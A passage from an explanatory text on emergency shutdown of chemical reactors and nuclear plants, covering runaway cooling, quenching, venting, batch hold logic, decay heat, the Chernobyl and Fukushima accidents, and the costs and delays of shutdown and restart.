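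After the feed stops, the accumulation determines how long cooling must continue. If the tank holds 5,000 litres at 30 percent accumulation, the reaction has yet to release 300,000 kJ of heat. A jacket that removes 200 kW needs at least 25 minutes to remove that heat, and longer in practice because the reaction slows as it runs out of material. Backup power is therefore worth having even if production will not continue. The European Commission's bulletin recommends redundant power so that a reaction can finish safely after a power cut.

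Stoessel adds that emergency cooling must not depend on the plant's utilities, that stirring is critical to it, and that it has limits if the contents can solidify. A layer of solid on a cold wall acts as insulation, so colder water may remove less heat. In one of his risk calculations, Stoessel counts two safeguards as reducing the risk: an automatic trip that stops the feed, which he expects to fail one time in ten, and a relief valve, which he expects to fail one time in a hundred. An operator can also turn on city water after a high-temperature alarm, but he does not count this step.

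### Quenching and inhibiting

A quench is a large amount of cold, compatible liquid that cools and dilutes the reactants. Suppose the 5,000-litre tank trips at 97°C with 30 percent unreacted and would otherwise peak at 127°C. To hold the tank at 97°C, a quench at 20°C with the same heat capacity per litre has to absorb the heat that would warm the original liquid by 30 K, while itself warming by 77 K. That takes 5,000 × 30 / 77, or about 1,950 litres. With full accumulation at 80°C, keeping the peak to 97°C would take about 5,400 litres, more than the tank originally held. A designer who relies on a quench has to leave room for it in every batch.

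HSE's *Quench Systems* advises designers to consider free space, foaming and level swell, which happens when bubbles rising through the liquid lift its surface. HSE also considers quenching questionable if a failed stirrer can cause the runaway, because the cold liquid must mix with the hot liquid to work. A badly chosen quench can react with the contents. Water, for example, gives off a great deal of heat when it meets concentrated sulphuric acid. HSE expects companies to test the quench for the conditions that could lead to a runaway. Even a successful quench may contaminate the batch irreversibly.

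An inhibitor is a chemical that interrupts the reaction. A small amount is enough, so it takes up little space, but it works only for certain reactions, mainly polymerisations, in which small molecules join into long chains. It doesn't remove the heat already in the tank, and it must be added early and mixed in. In 2012, acrylic acid began to polymerise in a storage tank at Nippon Shokubai's plant in Himeji, Japan. According to the European Commission's bulletin, workers saw white smoke coming from the vents, and the smoke kept them from adding water or inhibitor, so they sprayed the outside of the tank instead. The contents boiled about an hour later, and the tank exploded, killing a firefighter and injuring 36 other people.

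Plants usually store acrylic acid with an inhibitor under a gas that contains at least 5 percent oxygen, because the usual inhibitors need oxygen to work. Filling the tank with pure nitrogen, a common way to prevent a fire during a shutdown, would make the inhibitor less effective.

### Depressurising and dumping

Opening a vent lowers the pressure, which lowers the liquid's boiling point. As the liquid boils, the vapour carries heat away, often faster than a cooling jacket could. In Stoessel's acetone example, the reaction would peak at 81°C, but acetone boils at 56°C, so the temperature stays there while the reaction evaporates about 200 kg of acetone. The reaction gives off 200 kW at that point, and a 250 kW condenser can turn the vapour back into liquid. If the condenser depends on the same water supply that has just failed, the vapour escapes and could form a flammable cloud of about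 5,900 cubic metres.

The vent also has to open early enough. Stoessel compares two relief valve settings for the reaction that runs at 30°C. Set at 0.5 bar, the valve opens when the contents reach 79°C and the reaction gives off 240 watts per kilogram. Set at 4 bar, it opens at 125°C, when the reaction gives off 450 watts per kilogram, and its opening has to be about 50% wider. From 90°C, the mixture is prone to decompose within a day, so the valve opens before that point only at the lower setting. If the gas comes from decomposition rather than boiling, venting relieves the pressure but removes little heat.

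Venting too fast can also empty the tank. Level swell pushes liquid into the vent along with the vapour, as when someone opens a shaken bottle of soda, and a catch tank downstream has to collect it. HSE's *DISPOSE*, a report on large-scale venting experiments, describes reliable prediction of level swell as the missing step in designing relief systems, because the swell determines how much liquid the catch tank must hold. Venting can also boil off solvent that was diluting the reactants, leaving a more concentrated mixture.

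Singh (1992) describes venting straight to the atmosphere as simple, generally reliable and often cheap. But some companies don't fit a relief vent for runaway reactions, according to Etchells, because the equipment to treat the vapour may cost too much, the material may be too hazardous to release, or the vent may have to be impossibly large. Plants without a vent depend much more on stopping the feed and keeping the accumulation of unreacted material low.

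Dumping drains the contents into another tank, usually one that already holds a quench liquid. In the example, the second tank needs room for the 5,000 litres of product, the 1,950 litres of quench and any swell. Draining by gravity needs no pump, but it takes minutes, and some of the hot liquid remains in the first tank during that time. If the outlet blocks halfway, operators must manage two tanks, and the liquid left behind may no longer cover the stirrer. A dump tank also needs its own pressure relief, because the reaction may continue there.

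### Batch and continuous plants

Closing the feed valve helps only if the reactor is still receiving feed. The tank is a semi-batch reactor, which starts with one liquid and receives the other gradually. In an all-in batch, operators load everything at the start and then heat it, so accumulation begins at 100 percent and there is no feed to stop. Etchells therefore counts changing from all-in batch to semi-batch as a way to make a process inherently safer.

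The European Commission's bulletin describes what can happen without that option. A plant making synthetic resin loaded a reactor with 40 tonnes of material containing 75 percent of the reactive ingredient instead of 50 percent, which increased the adiabatic temperature rise by roughly half. The reaction ran away, the safety valve was too small, and the vessel burst, killing three people.

A continuous plant takes in feed and sends out product all the time. Its reactor is often smaller for the same output, and the accumulation stays roughly constant, so engineers know fairly well what will remain in the reactor after a trip. However, the flow often carries heat away. If it stops in a long tubular reactor, hot liquid stays next to the catalyst, and some sections may overheat even though no new feed is arriving. Operators may therefore keep the flow going with an inert liquid or gas in place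 of the feed.

### Hold, stop and abort

A batch plant runs its recipe as a series of steps, such as filling, heating and feeding. ISA's *Batch Control* (2010), an edition of the first part of the batch control standard ISA-88, has an annex on the states a step can be in. Three commands interrupt a running step.

| Command | What the control program does | Can the batch continue? |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Moves the step to a known condition and waits | Yes, after a restart command |
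| Stop | Ends the step through a controlled sequence | No |
| Abort | Ends the step faster, and not necessarily under control | No |

Command names and details vary between products. According to *Stop a batch*, a page in a Rockwell Automation software manual, the stop command is only for non-emergencies, and a stopped batch can't be restarted.

These states describe the control program, and engineers have to specify what each command does to the equipment. A hold during feeding should close the feed valve while stirring and cooling continue. Hold logic that closes every valve also shuts off the cooling water. Under the standard's definition, an abort command sends a step that needs no abort sequence straight to the aborted state, so the screen may show "aborted" while every valve stays where it was.

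In *When is it appropriate to abort a batch in the BOI?*, a reply on a forum for users of Emerson's control systems, the writer prefers a hold to an abort as the usual fail-safe response because the batch can recover from a hold. (The BOI is the operator's batch screen.) The writer has never seen pharmaceutical operators abort a product batch without consulting other departments, though this is one practitioner's experience in an industry where a batch can be very valuable. A runaway reaction needs an automatic trip because a reaction that warms by 4°C a minute leaves no time for such consultation.

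A hold also doesn't stop the reactions, and a mixture that is stable for an hour may not be stable for a weekend. According to Masaryk University's *Safety lecture* (2020), even a reaction in the safest of Stoessel's classes shouldn't stay very long in conditions where heat builds up. At Seveso in Italy in 1976, operators interrupted a batch by shutting off the steam and the stirrer, and it later ran away (Salim and Sharratt, *Chemical Reaction Safety Workshop*, 2019). Hold logic therefore needs a time limit and a next step. Safe-parking, which means holding a process at a chosen operating point, needs the same kind of analysis.

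Continuous plants can use similar logic. ISA's *Automating procedures in the continuous process* describes a fault state in which the system waits for a recovery command. The recovery step may drain poor-quality product to a waste tank, flush a pipe or coordinate with another system before the plant can restart.

### What an emergency stop leaves behind

In a planned shutdown, operators finish the feed, let the reaction run to completion, cool the tank, empty it and flush the pipes, closing each valve after its step. A trip can happen at any point in the batch and immediately moves the valves to their safe positions. The tank may then be half full of partly reacted liquid, with reactant still in the feed pipe and the water valve wide open. If the quench has operated, the tank is fuller and its contents don't match any recipe.

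*Process Upsets Require Focus* (2024), an American Institute of Chemical Engineers safety bulletin for plant workers, points out that equipment and valves may be in different positions after an emergency shutdown than after a normal one. Companies may therefore have separate restart procedures for the two. The batch program can also fail to match the state of the plant. If the protection system trips and closes the feed valve, the program may still be in its feeding step and commanding flow. If someone then resets the trip without putting the program on hold, the valve can reopen at once. Designers usually make the trip put the program on hold, and have the recovery procedure begin with a check of the actual levels, temperatures and valve positions.

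### Upstream and downstream

A tripped tank also affects the units connected to it. Suppose a unit upstream makes the tank's feed at 100 litres a minute and keeps running after the tank trips. If a buffer tank between them has 6,000 litres of free space, the operators have an hour to restart the tripped tank, slow the upstream unit or shut it down too. Without a buffer, the pressure or level upstream starts to rise immediately, and a second trip may follow. The effects of the false reading at the oil separator in the previous section spread in this way.

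The column, by contrast, loses its feed while its heater is still on, so the liquid at the bottom can boil away and leave residue on hot metal. Operators can cut the heat, or return all the condensed vapour to the column and let it circulate without making product. They also have to keep the recycle stream from sending more reactant into the tripped tank.

Cooling also lowers the pressure in the tank, so liquid from a unit at higher pressure may flow back into it through a leaking valve. The European Commission's bulletin lists backflow from linked units, changes in recycle streams and disturbances in shared equipment among the standard causes of upsets. A sealed tank can cool enough to create a vacuum, which may crush it or draw in air, so some shutdown sequences let in nitrogen as the temperature drops.

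Planned and emergency shutdowns often run in different orders. Operators planning a shutdown usually begin at the feed end, so that each unit can use up what the previous one has sent it. An emergency shutdown begins wherever the fault is, and the units on both sides have to adapt. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to interrupt AI systems, Perez (2026) uses the process plant as the model of a sequenced shutdown and the railway as the model of a networked one. He notes that real cases can combine features of both, and connected chemical units are one such case.

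Shared services limit how many units can stop at once. A power failure may trip five units in the same minute. If all five depressurise into one flare that is too small for the combined flow, pressure builds up in the shared pipe and each unit empties more slowly than its designers calculated. Designers can make the flare larger or stagger the depressurising, starting with the unit that can safely wait the least. Staggering is possible only if the other units stay safe while they wait, which depends on how much unreacted material they contain and whether their cooling still works.

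## How is a reactor shut down, and why must cooling continue?

A nuclear reactor resembles an all-in batch because operators load at least a year's fuel into the core before starting it. They have no feed to cut off, so they have to stop the reaction itself, which takes a few seconds. The fuel keeps giving off heat for years afterwards, and operators can't stop that heat with a valve or a chemical.

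### The chain reaction and the scram

The heat comes from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei, mostly uranium-235. When such a nucleus absorbs a neutron, a small uncharged particle, it usually splits into two lighter nuclei, which fly apart and heat the fuel. It also releases two or three new neutrons, each of which may split another nucleus. If on average exactly one neutron from each fission causes another, the power stays constant. If more than one does, the power rises, and if fewer do, the reaction dies out. Reactivity is a measure of how far a reactor is from this balance. Adding reactivity raises the power, and removing it lowers it.

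Slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235 than fast ones, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. In most power reactors, the moderator is ordinary water, which also carries the heat away. Control rods contain a material such as boron, which absorbs neutrons without releasing new ones. Inserting the rods further into the core leaves fewer neutrons for the chain reaction.

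Nearly all the new neutrons appear at the moment of fission, but a little under 1 percent appear seconds or even minutes later. As long as the chain reaction depends on these delayed neutrons, the power changes slowly enough for a controller to follow.

In a planned shutdown, operators lower the power over several hours. They insert the rods in steps, or add dissolved boron to the water, and reduce the steam flow to the turbine to match. This lets the metal cool gradually, which limits the stress on thick parts. A scram instead inserts all the shutdown rods at once. In a pressurised-water reactor, where high pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. When the current stops, the rods fall into the core within about three seconds. In a boiling-water reactor, where the core makes the steam for the turbine, the rods enter from below, and water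 pressurised by stored gas drives them up. Fission power drops to a few percent almost at once and fades over the next few minutes as the delayed neutrons run out.

Rods that drop when the current stops are another case of de-energise to trip. US law requires something close to this. Criterion 23 in Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50 requires designers to make a protection system "fail into a safe state", or into another state shown to be acceptable on other grounds. The criterion covers disconnection, loss of electric power or instrument air, and harsh conditions such as fire, steam, water and radiation. Like IEC 61511, it allows a device that does not move to its safe position when it loses power, as long as the designer can justify it.

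Other criteria in the same appendix require designers to allow for stuck rods and to provide two independent ways of controlling reactivity that work on different principles. One of them must be able to keep the chain reaction stopped when the core is cold. A separate rule requires boiling-water reactors to have equipment that automatically stops the pumps circulating water through the core if the reactor fails to scram. With less flow, more of the water turns to steam, which slows neutrons poorly, so the power falls.

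### Chernobyl: rods that first added reactivity

Steam had the opposite effect in the Soviet RBMK reactor at Chernobyl. Its moderator was graphite, so it didn't need the water to slow neutrons, and the water mostly absorbed them. When the water boiled, it absorbed fewer neutrons, so the power could rise and produce more steam.

*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a revised account by the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisory group, reports that steam in the core increased reactivity at the time of the accident, although the design documents stated that steam would reduce it. Calculations for a core in its normal refuelling cycle showed that losing all the water would add four to five times as much reactivity as the delayed neutrons account for. Once the added reactivity exceeds the delayed neutrons' share, the chain reaction can grow without them, and the power can multiply in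 a fraction of a second.

The rods had a defect too. Most had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part, to keep water out of the channel when the rod was withdrawn. With the rod fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod moved down, the graphite pushed out the water below it. Graphite absorbs far fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity at the bottom of the core rose before the absorber arrived. The IAEA calls this a positive scram effect and notes that its size depended on how the power was distributed and how the reactor was running.

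The rods were also slow, taking 18 seconds to go all the way in through their narrow, water-filled channels. At that average speed, about 0.4 metres a second, the graphite would take roughly three seconds to push out the lower 1.25 metres of water.

On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl's Unit 4 were preparing to test the turbine generator. They had trouble raising the power, partly because xenon, which absorbs neutrons, had built up in the fuel, so they withdrew many of the control rods. The World Nuclear Association's *Sequence of Events* puts the power at about 200 MW of heat, a small fraction of normal. Calculations after the accident put the remaining margin at the equivalent of eight control rods, against a required minimum of 15. The operators may not have known this, because the computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes,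 according to the IAEA.

An operator pressed the trip button at 01:23:40. Three seconds later, alarms showed that the power was rising too fast, according to the timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. The operating log records severe shocks and rods that stopped before they reached the bottom. Some experts have attributed the start of the surge to water boiling as the pumps slowed down, and others to the graphite in the rods. The three-second delay fits the graphite explanation but doesn't prove it, because boiling was also adding reactivity by then.

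Under either explanation, the reactor was in a state where a scram could make things worse before it made them better. The operators had removed the absorber that would otherwise have been partly in place when the scram began. After the accident, engineers changed the position of the withdrawn rods relative to the core.

### Decay heat

Course slides from Tokai University (2025) on the IAEA's design standard list three things a reactor needs for safety: control of reactivity, removal of heat and confinement of radioactive material. Stopping the chain reaction provides only the first, and all three must continue after a scram.

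The heat that remains after shutdown comes from the fragments of earlier fissions, which are radioactive and warm the fuel as they decay. *Reactor Operation Summary* (1993), a US Department of Energy training text, puts the energy released after the moment of fission at about 7 percent of the total. This energy is part of the reactor's normal output while it runs. A scram stops fission but not the decay, and Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, gives the heat just after shutdown as 6 to 7 percent of full power.

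A common approximation, which engineers attribute to the physicists Way and Wigner, gives the decline over time:

P / P₀ = 0.0622 × [t^−0.2 − (t + T)^−0.2]

P is the decay heat, P₀ is the power before shutdown, t is the time since shutdown, and T is how long the reactor had been running, with t and T in seconds. The first term describes how the heat fades, and the second corrects for the limited running time, because a reactor that has run for only a few days has built up fewer long-lived fragments.

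For a reactor that has produced 3,000 MW of heat for a year (about 31.6 million seconds), t is 86,400 seconds one day after shutdown. The first term is 0.1030 and the second is 0.0316, so the decay heat is 0.0622 × 0.0714, or 0.44 percent of full power, which is about 13 MW. Boiling away a kilogram of water at atmospheric pressure takes 2.26 megajoules, so 13 MW boils away about 6 kg of water every second.

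| Time after shutdown | Share of full power | Decay heat | Water boiled each second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3.7% | 112 MW | 50 kg |
| 1 hour | 1.0% | 30 MW | 13 kg |
| 1 day | 0.44% | 13 MW | 6 kg |
| 30 days | 0.13% | 4 MW | 1.7 kg |

In the first day after shutdown, the fuel gives off as much heat as it does in about nine minutes at full power, enough to boil away some 700 tonnes of water. The jacket on the chemical tank in the earlier example removed heat at 200 kW and had done most of the cooling within an hour. A month after shutdown, the reactor still needs heat removed at about 20 times that rate.

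The formula is rough and tends to overestimate. Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* puts measured values within a factor of two of such calculations. It warns that textbook formulas work best for the first few days, so the one-month figure is probably too high. The laboratory also doubts the attribution, because neither of the papers usually cited seems to contain the formula. For detailed work, engineers add up many more terms. The American standard described in Argonne's *Decay Heat* uses 23 exponential terms for each of four fissionable isotopes. The latest edition of an international standard, ISO's *Decay heat power in non-recycled nuclear fuels*, covers fuel that stays in the reactor longer.

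### Where the heat goes in hot and cold shutdown

After a scram, the chain reaction has stopped, but the water may still be near 300°C and under high pressure, a state called hot shutdown. In cold shutdown, the water is below its normal boiling point, under about 93°C in US practice, and operators can lower the pressure and eventually open the reactor. The heat takes a different route in each state. In a pressurised-water reactor, it first passes through a steam generator, a heat exchanger in which the reactor's water boils a separate supply of water.

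| State | Path of the heat | What has to work |
|---|---|---|
| Full power | Core, steam generators, turbine, condenser, then river, sea or air | Coolant, feedwater and condenser pumps |
| Hot shutdown | Core, steam generators, then steam to the condenser or straight into the air | A supply of feedwater, and coolant flow by pump or natural circulation |
| Cold shutdown | Core, a low-pressure heat exchanger, an intermediate water loop, then river, sea or air | Pumps in each loop and the power to run them |

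When moving from hot to cold shutdown, operators usually cool the reactor by no more than about 55°C an hour, because faster cooling stresses the thick steel vessel. Cooling the water also adds reactivity in most designs, so the cold core needs more absorber to keep the chain reaction stopped.

Mankamo, Kim and Samanta (1993), in *Technical Specification Action Statements Requiring Shutdown*, studied the Grand Gulf boiling-water reactor in Mississippi. Its operating rules allowed 12 hours to reach hot shutdown and another 24 to reach cold shutdown. For cases where several trains of the cooling-water system had failed and the plant had to shut down, the researchers recommended cutting the total from 36 hours to 12, because the plant had other equipment that could remove decay heat in the cold state. It is harder to decide whether to shut down at all while those cooling-water trains are broken.

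Cold shutdown gives people more time if something fails. Suppose 100 tonnes of water at its boiling point cover the fuel, at atmospheric pressure. If all cooling stops an hour after the scram, the water boils away in about two and a half hours. If cooling stops a day after the scram, the water lasts about five hours, and if it stops a month after, about 16 hours.

A reactor still needs staff sixteen hours into a shutdown. On 20 March 1990, the Vogtle plant in Georgia lost all its vital AC power during a shutdown. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then reviewed shutdown conditions across the country. The NRC's *Shutdown and Low-Power Operation at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* (1993) concludes that plants had adequately protected the public, but that numerous significant events had occurred. It traces the weaknesses mainly to "the false premise that 'shutdown' means 'safe.'"

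The regulations on eCFR require one system that can remove decay heat using either grid or on-site power, even if one component fails, and another that carries heat to an ultimate heat sink, such as a river or the sea. Losing power makes the control rods drop, but it also stops the electric pumps that carry the heat away. An ordinary electric pump can't keep running without power, so designers provide diesel generators, batteries and steam-driven pumps.

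### Fukushima Daiichi: a successful scram without cooling

At Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the three reactors that were running on 11 March 2011 scrammed automatically when a huge earthquake struck. The control rods went in and stopped the chain reactions. The earthquake also damaged the power lines to the site (NucNet, *IAEA Fukushima Report*, 2015), and diesel generators took over. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the seawater pumps, most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment. By then, decay heat had fallen to about 1 percent of full power.

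Unit 1 had a cooling system that needed no pump. Steam from the reactor rose into pipes inside a tank of water, condensed, and flowed back by gravity. The pipes passed through the containment, the strong shell around the reactor, and had valves that would close automatically if a pipe burst. The detection logic treated a loss of control power as a burst pipe and signalled the valves to close. This was the safe response to a leak, but it stopped the system from removing heat from the reactor. Without working instruments, managers at the site believed for hours that the system was still cooling the reactor.

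Pumps driven by the reactors' steam kept adding water for about three days at Unit 2 and a day and a half at Unit 3. This delayed the damage, but the steam went into a pool inside the containment, and with the seawater pumps gone, nothing removed the heat from that pool. The cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 all melted.

Without enough cooling, the reactors then failed to confine their radioactive material. Hot fuel cladding reacted with steam and produced hydrogen, which later exploded in the reactor buildings. As pressure rose in the containments, operators had to vent radioactive gas to keep them from failing. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the releases led to the evacuation of more than 100,000 people, and many still couldn't return home in 2015.

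Units 5 and 6, on the same site, avoided core damage. One air-cooled diesel generator at Unit 6 survived the flood, and workers used it to power both units, which reached cold shutdown nine days later. Cooling them was easier because both reactors had been out of operation for months and produced much less heat.

The IAEA found that people had assumed a plant would never lose all electrical power for more than a short period, and had not considered a crisis in several reactors at once. US rules have required plants to cope with a loss of AC power since 1988, but only for a specified duration. Engineers set that duration based on how many emergency power supplies the plant has, how reliable they are, how often grid power fails, and how long it probably takes to restore. A tsunami that disables the emergency supplies and blocks the roads makes most of those estimates wrong at once. After the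 accident, several countries added backup power and water supplies.

### What passive cooling changes

Newer designs try to remove decay heat without pumps. Water expands when it warms, so hot water from the core rises and cooler, denser water sinks to replace it. This natural circulation carries heat to a heat exchanger placed above the core, as long as the exchanger stays cooler than the core.

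Westinghouse's AP1000, a pressurised-water reactor that now runs in China and at Vogtle, puts such an exchanger in a large tank inside the containment. The valves that start the flow open when they lose air or electricity. After some hours the water in the tank boils, and the steam condenses on the inside of the steel containment and drains back. Air rises past the outside of the steel, and water from a tank on the roof runs down it. The design is meant to work for 72 hours without AC power or operator action, after which someone has to refill the roof tank.

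In the example 3,000 MW reactor, the decay heat from those three days would boil away about 1,500 tonnes of water. Passive cooling doesn't reduce this heat, but it means people have to bring water and a small pump within three days instead of starting a diesel generator within seconds or minutes.

Passive cooling of this kind comes closer to the fail-safe valves on the chemical tank, because a loss of power starts the cooling instead of stopping it. The safe state needs less power and fewer actions, but it still depends on open valves, intact pipes and water in the tanks. Unit 1 at Fukushima also had passive cooling, and closed valves were enough to stop it. Natural circulation also drives the water with much less force than a pump does, so trapped gas or a partly closed valve can slow the flow more easily. Designers therefore have to test it under many conditions, including low water levels.

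Smaller reactors are easier to cool after shutdown because decay heat is proportional to the power at which the reactor was running. A day after shutdown, a reactor that had run at 200 MW of heat would give off about 0.9 MW, enough to boil roughly 34 tonnes of water a day. A surrounding pool of several thousand tonnes can absorb the heat for months, provided that it doesn't leak and the heat can still get from the fuel to the water.

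## What does a shutdown cost, and why is it slow to reverse?

A trip moves valves or rods within seconds, but the plant may then stand idle for hours or weeks. Costs build up throughout that time, and some fall on people who have no share in the plant. In the inequality for deciding whether to stop, the single number C represents all of these costs combined.

| Cost | Where it comes from | Who bears it first |
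|---|---|---|
| Lost output | Product or electricity the plant would have sold | The owner |
| Replacement supply | Customers turn to a dearer source | Customers, or the owner if it promised delivery |
| Spoiled material | Half-finished batches, and liquid that sets in pipes | The owner |
| Flaring | Gas the plant can't process and has to burn | The owner, who loses the gas, and neighbours, who get smoke and noise |
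| Wear | Metal that shrinks and expands as it cools and reheats | The owner, often years later |
| Investigation | Staff and inspectors look for the cause while the plant waits | The owner, and sometimes the public |
| Restart risk | Accidents while the plant starts up again | Workers and neighbours, as well as the owner and its insurer |

Adding up the rows can count the same money twice, and lost output and replacement supply are the easiest to confuse.

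### Lost sales and replacement power

A 1,000 MW power plant that is off for one day fails to deliver 24,000 MWh. At 40 dollars per MWh, the owner loses 960,000 dollars in sales. But an idle plant uses less fuel. If fuel costs 6 dollars per MWh, the owner saves 144,000 dollars, so the net loss is 816,000 dollars.

Other power plants fill the gap. If they burn fuel that costs 30 dollars per MWh and sell their power at the same 40 dollars, they collect the 960,000 dollars, spend 720,000 on fuel and keep 240,000. Society loses 576,000 dollars, which is the increase in fuel costs. The rest of the first owner's loss is a gain to the other owners.

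When a reactor shuts down, the price of electricity also tends to rise, because grid operators use the cheapest plants first and have to replace the lost output with power from a more expensive one. NRC's *Replacement Energy Cost Estimates for Nuclear Power Plants*, published in 2021, estimates this rise by simulating the US electricity market. The modellers simulated each region with all its nuclear plants and then without one of them, and they call the difference in price the replacement energy cost. In most regions, they tried removing a unit they expected to have little effect on the price and then one they expected to have a large effect, which gives a range. Multiplying the price rise by the plant's lost output gives the cost of the outage.

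| Region | Modelled price rise in 2026, per MWh | Cost of losing 1,000 MW for a day |
|---|---|---|
| PJM (New Jersey to Illinois) | $0.16 to $0.87 | $3,800 to $21,000 |
| Texas | $1.54 | $37,000 |
| New England | $2.77 to $3.96 | $66,000 to $95,000 |

These amounts are only 0.4 to 10 percent of the lost sales because they exclude the 40 dollars per MWh that customers would have paid anyway.

But the other buyers in the region may have to pay the higher price too. NRC's *Replacement Energy Costs*, guidance for the agency's own analysts, therefore multiplies the price rise by the region's entire demand. In its example, one extra day of outage in PJM in April 2023 costs consumers between 160,888 and 737,405 dollars. With the price rise for 2026 and the demand growth assumed in the guidance, a day costs between about 350,000 and 1.9 million dollars. These figures probably overstate what consumers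 pay straight away, because most power is sold under contracts, and NRC notes that contract prices don't usually follow the daily market.

A contract can make a trip much more expensive for the owner. An owner who has contracted to sell 24,000 MWh at 40 dollars per MWh has to buy that power elsewhere when the plant trips. If the market price that day is 200 dollars per MWh, the owner pays 4.8 million dollars for electricity that brings in 960,000 dollars.

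NRC's model would miss a day like that because it leaves out price spikes from unexpected outages and extreme weather. The agency also interpolated the 2026 values between simulations of 2025 and 2030, using demand forecasts from 2018 and gas-price forecasts from 2019. The values are estimates for a typical year, and this year's market may be quite different. In Texas, the modelled price rise for 2026 is $3.99 in summer and $0.49 in winter. Owners can schedule a planned shutdown for a season when the price rise is small, but a trip can happen at any time, including the hottest days of summer.

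How much output a chemical plant loses in a shutdown depends on whether it can catch up afterward. A plant that normally runs at 80 percent of capacity can make up a lost day by running at full capacity for four days. A plant that already runs at full capacity can't make up the lost day, although the company may be able to supply its customers from stock for a while.

### Spoiled material and flaring

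If the quench operates in the example tank, the 5,000 litres of product become 6,950 litres of unsaleable mixture. Suppose the product would have sold for 8 dollars a litre and the mixture costs 1 dollar a litre to dispose of. The company loses about 47,000 dollars, even if the tank is running again the same afternoon. A liquid that sets when it cools can cost far more, because workers may have to cut out the blocked pipes and replace them.

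Continuous plants often lose material through the flare, a burner on a tall stack. They burn gas there during a shutdown to lower the pressure, and again during the restart, when the first product is usually too impure to sell.

Suppose an ethylene plant makes 50 tonnes an hour and its product takes 12 hours after a restart to reach the right purity. If the plant can't recycle the impure gas, it sends 600 tonnes to the flare, worth 540,000 dollars at 900 dollars a tonne. If 98 percent of the gas burns, the flare gives off about 1,850 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and 12 tonnes of ethylene escape unburnt. The owner may have to pay a fine, but the people living nearby bear most of the smoke, noise and light.

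### Wear from cooling and heating

Metal shrinks as it cools. When the inside of a thick steel wall cools faster than the outside, the inner layer tries to shrink while the rest of the wall holds it back, and this stretches the inner surface. If the inside cools at a steady rate, the temperature difference across the wall settles at about:

temperature difference = cooling rate × thickness² / (2 × thermal diffusivity)

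Thermal diffusivity measures how fast a temperature change spreads through a material, and for ordinary steel it is about 12 mm² per second. When a reactor vessel with a wall 200 mm thick cools at the usual limit of 55°C an hour, the temperature differs by about 25°C across the wall. That difference puts the inner surface under a stress of roughly 60 megapascals, about a quarter of the stress that permanently deforms ordinary structural steel. Cooling twice as fast would double the stress, and a wall twice as thick would quadruple it. The chemical tank's wall might be only 10 mm thick, so even when the tank cools at 4°C a minute, the difference across the wall is less than half a degree.

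A stress well below the breaking point can still crack metal if it recurs often enough. Engineers commonly keep track of this with Miner's rule, in which each cycle uses up a fraction of the part's life:

life used = slow cycles / slow cycles to failure + fast cycles / fast cycles to failure

Suppose a pipe junction can survive 2,000 slow shutdowns or 200 fast trips, and replacing it costs 4 million dollars. Each slow shutdown then uses up 2,000 dollars' worth of the junction, and each fast trip uses up 20,000 dollars' worth. This cost is easy to leave out of C because nobody pays it on the day of the trip. The same limits apply when the plant heats up again, which is one reason operators can't restart it quickly.

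### Why does starting take longer than stopping?

The protection system can stop the process without a diagnosis, because it closes the feed and opens the water whether the tank overheated from a failed pump or a delivery of strong feed. Before restarting, people need to know which it was, because the same fault may still be there. They also have to check whether the trip itself did any damage and whether every valve and level is where the startup procedure assumes it is.

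Heating can take hours even when nothing is wrong. *Lessons Learned from Scenarios Found during PHA of Startup, Shutdown, and Online Maintenance* (Bridges and Bridges, 2020) describes the acetylene reactors of an ethylene plant in Jubail, Saudi Arabia, where operators had to raise the temperature by only 1°C every five minutes, changing the setting by hand while watching for sudden rises. At that rate, warming a reactor by 60°C takes five hours.

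The units at a large site also restart in sequence, since one may need steam or feed from another that is still cold. If the first unit takes a day longer than planned, the others may have to wait with their heaters and pumps already running.

Finally, someone has to approve the restart. Often the company decides for itself, but a regulator may have a say. In January 2022, Bruce Power took Unit 1 of its nuclear station in Ontario off line after a moderator spill. According to the Canadian regulator, CNSC, the company didn't need the commission's approval to restart once it had solved the problem, because it had recently refurbished the unit.

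### Waiting for xenon to decay

Some reactors must stay shut down for more than a day, even if every check is finished and everyone agrees to restart, because of xenon-135, the neutron-absorbing gas that made it hard to raise the power at Chernobyl. *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004), a training text for Canadian heavy-water reactors, gives its neutron absorption as more than 4,000 times that of uranium-235.

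About 95 percent of the xenon comes from iodine-135, which fission produces and which absorbs no neutrons. Iodine-135 decays into xenon with a half-life of 6.6 hours. In a running CANDU reactor, neutrons destroy about 90 percent of the xenon, and the other 10 percent decays with a half-life of 9.1 hours. Xenon production and loss come into balance after about 35 hours at full power.

When the reactor trips, the neutrons disappear, and so does 90 percent of the loss. The iodine already in the fuel goes on turning into xenon. With the half-lives and shares above, the amount of xenon t hours after the trip, compared with the amount just before it, is:

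xenon(t) / xenon(0) = 26.1 × 2^(−t/9.1) − 25.1 × 2^(−t/6.6)

CANDU engineers measure reactivity in mk. A reactor runs steadily when each fission causes exactly one more, and 1 mk is a departure of one thousandth from that balance. In normal operation the xenon lowers reactivity by 28 mk, which gives the following rough values.

| Hours after the trip | Xenon compared with normal | Reactivity the xenon takes away |
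|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 28 mk |
| 5 | 3.0 | 84 mk |
| 10 | 3.4 | 95 mk |
| 24 | 2.2 | 61 mk |
| 35 | 1.2 | 33 mk |
| 72 | 0.1 | 3 mk |

CANDU operators can offset extra xenon by withdrawing adjuster rods, which normally sit in the core and absorb neutrons. Withdrawing them adds at most 15 to 20 mk of reactivity, depending on the reactor. According to *CANDU Fundamentals*, the xenon exceeds what the rods can offset 35 to 40 minutes after a trip from full power, and the reactor then can't restart until about 35 hours after the trip. For a 1,000 MW plant at 40 dollars per MWh, that wait means 1.4 million dollars in lost sales.

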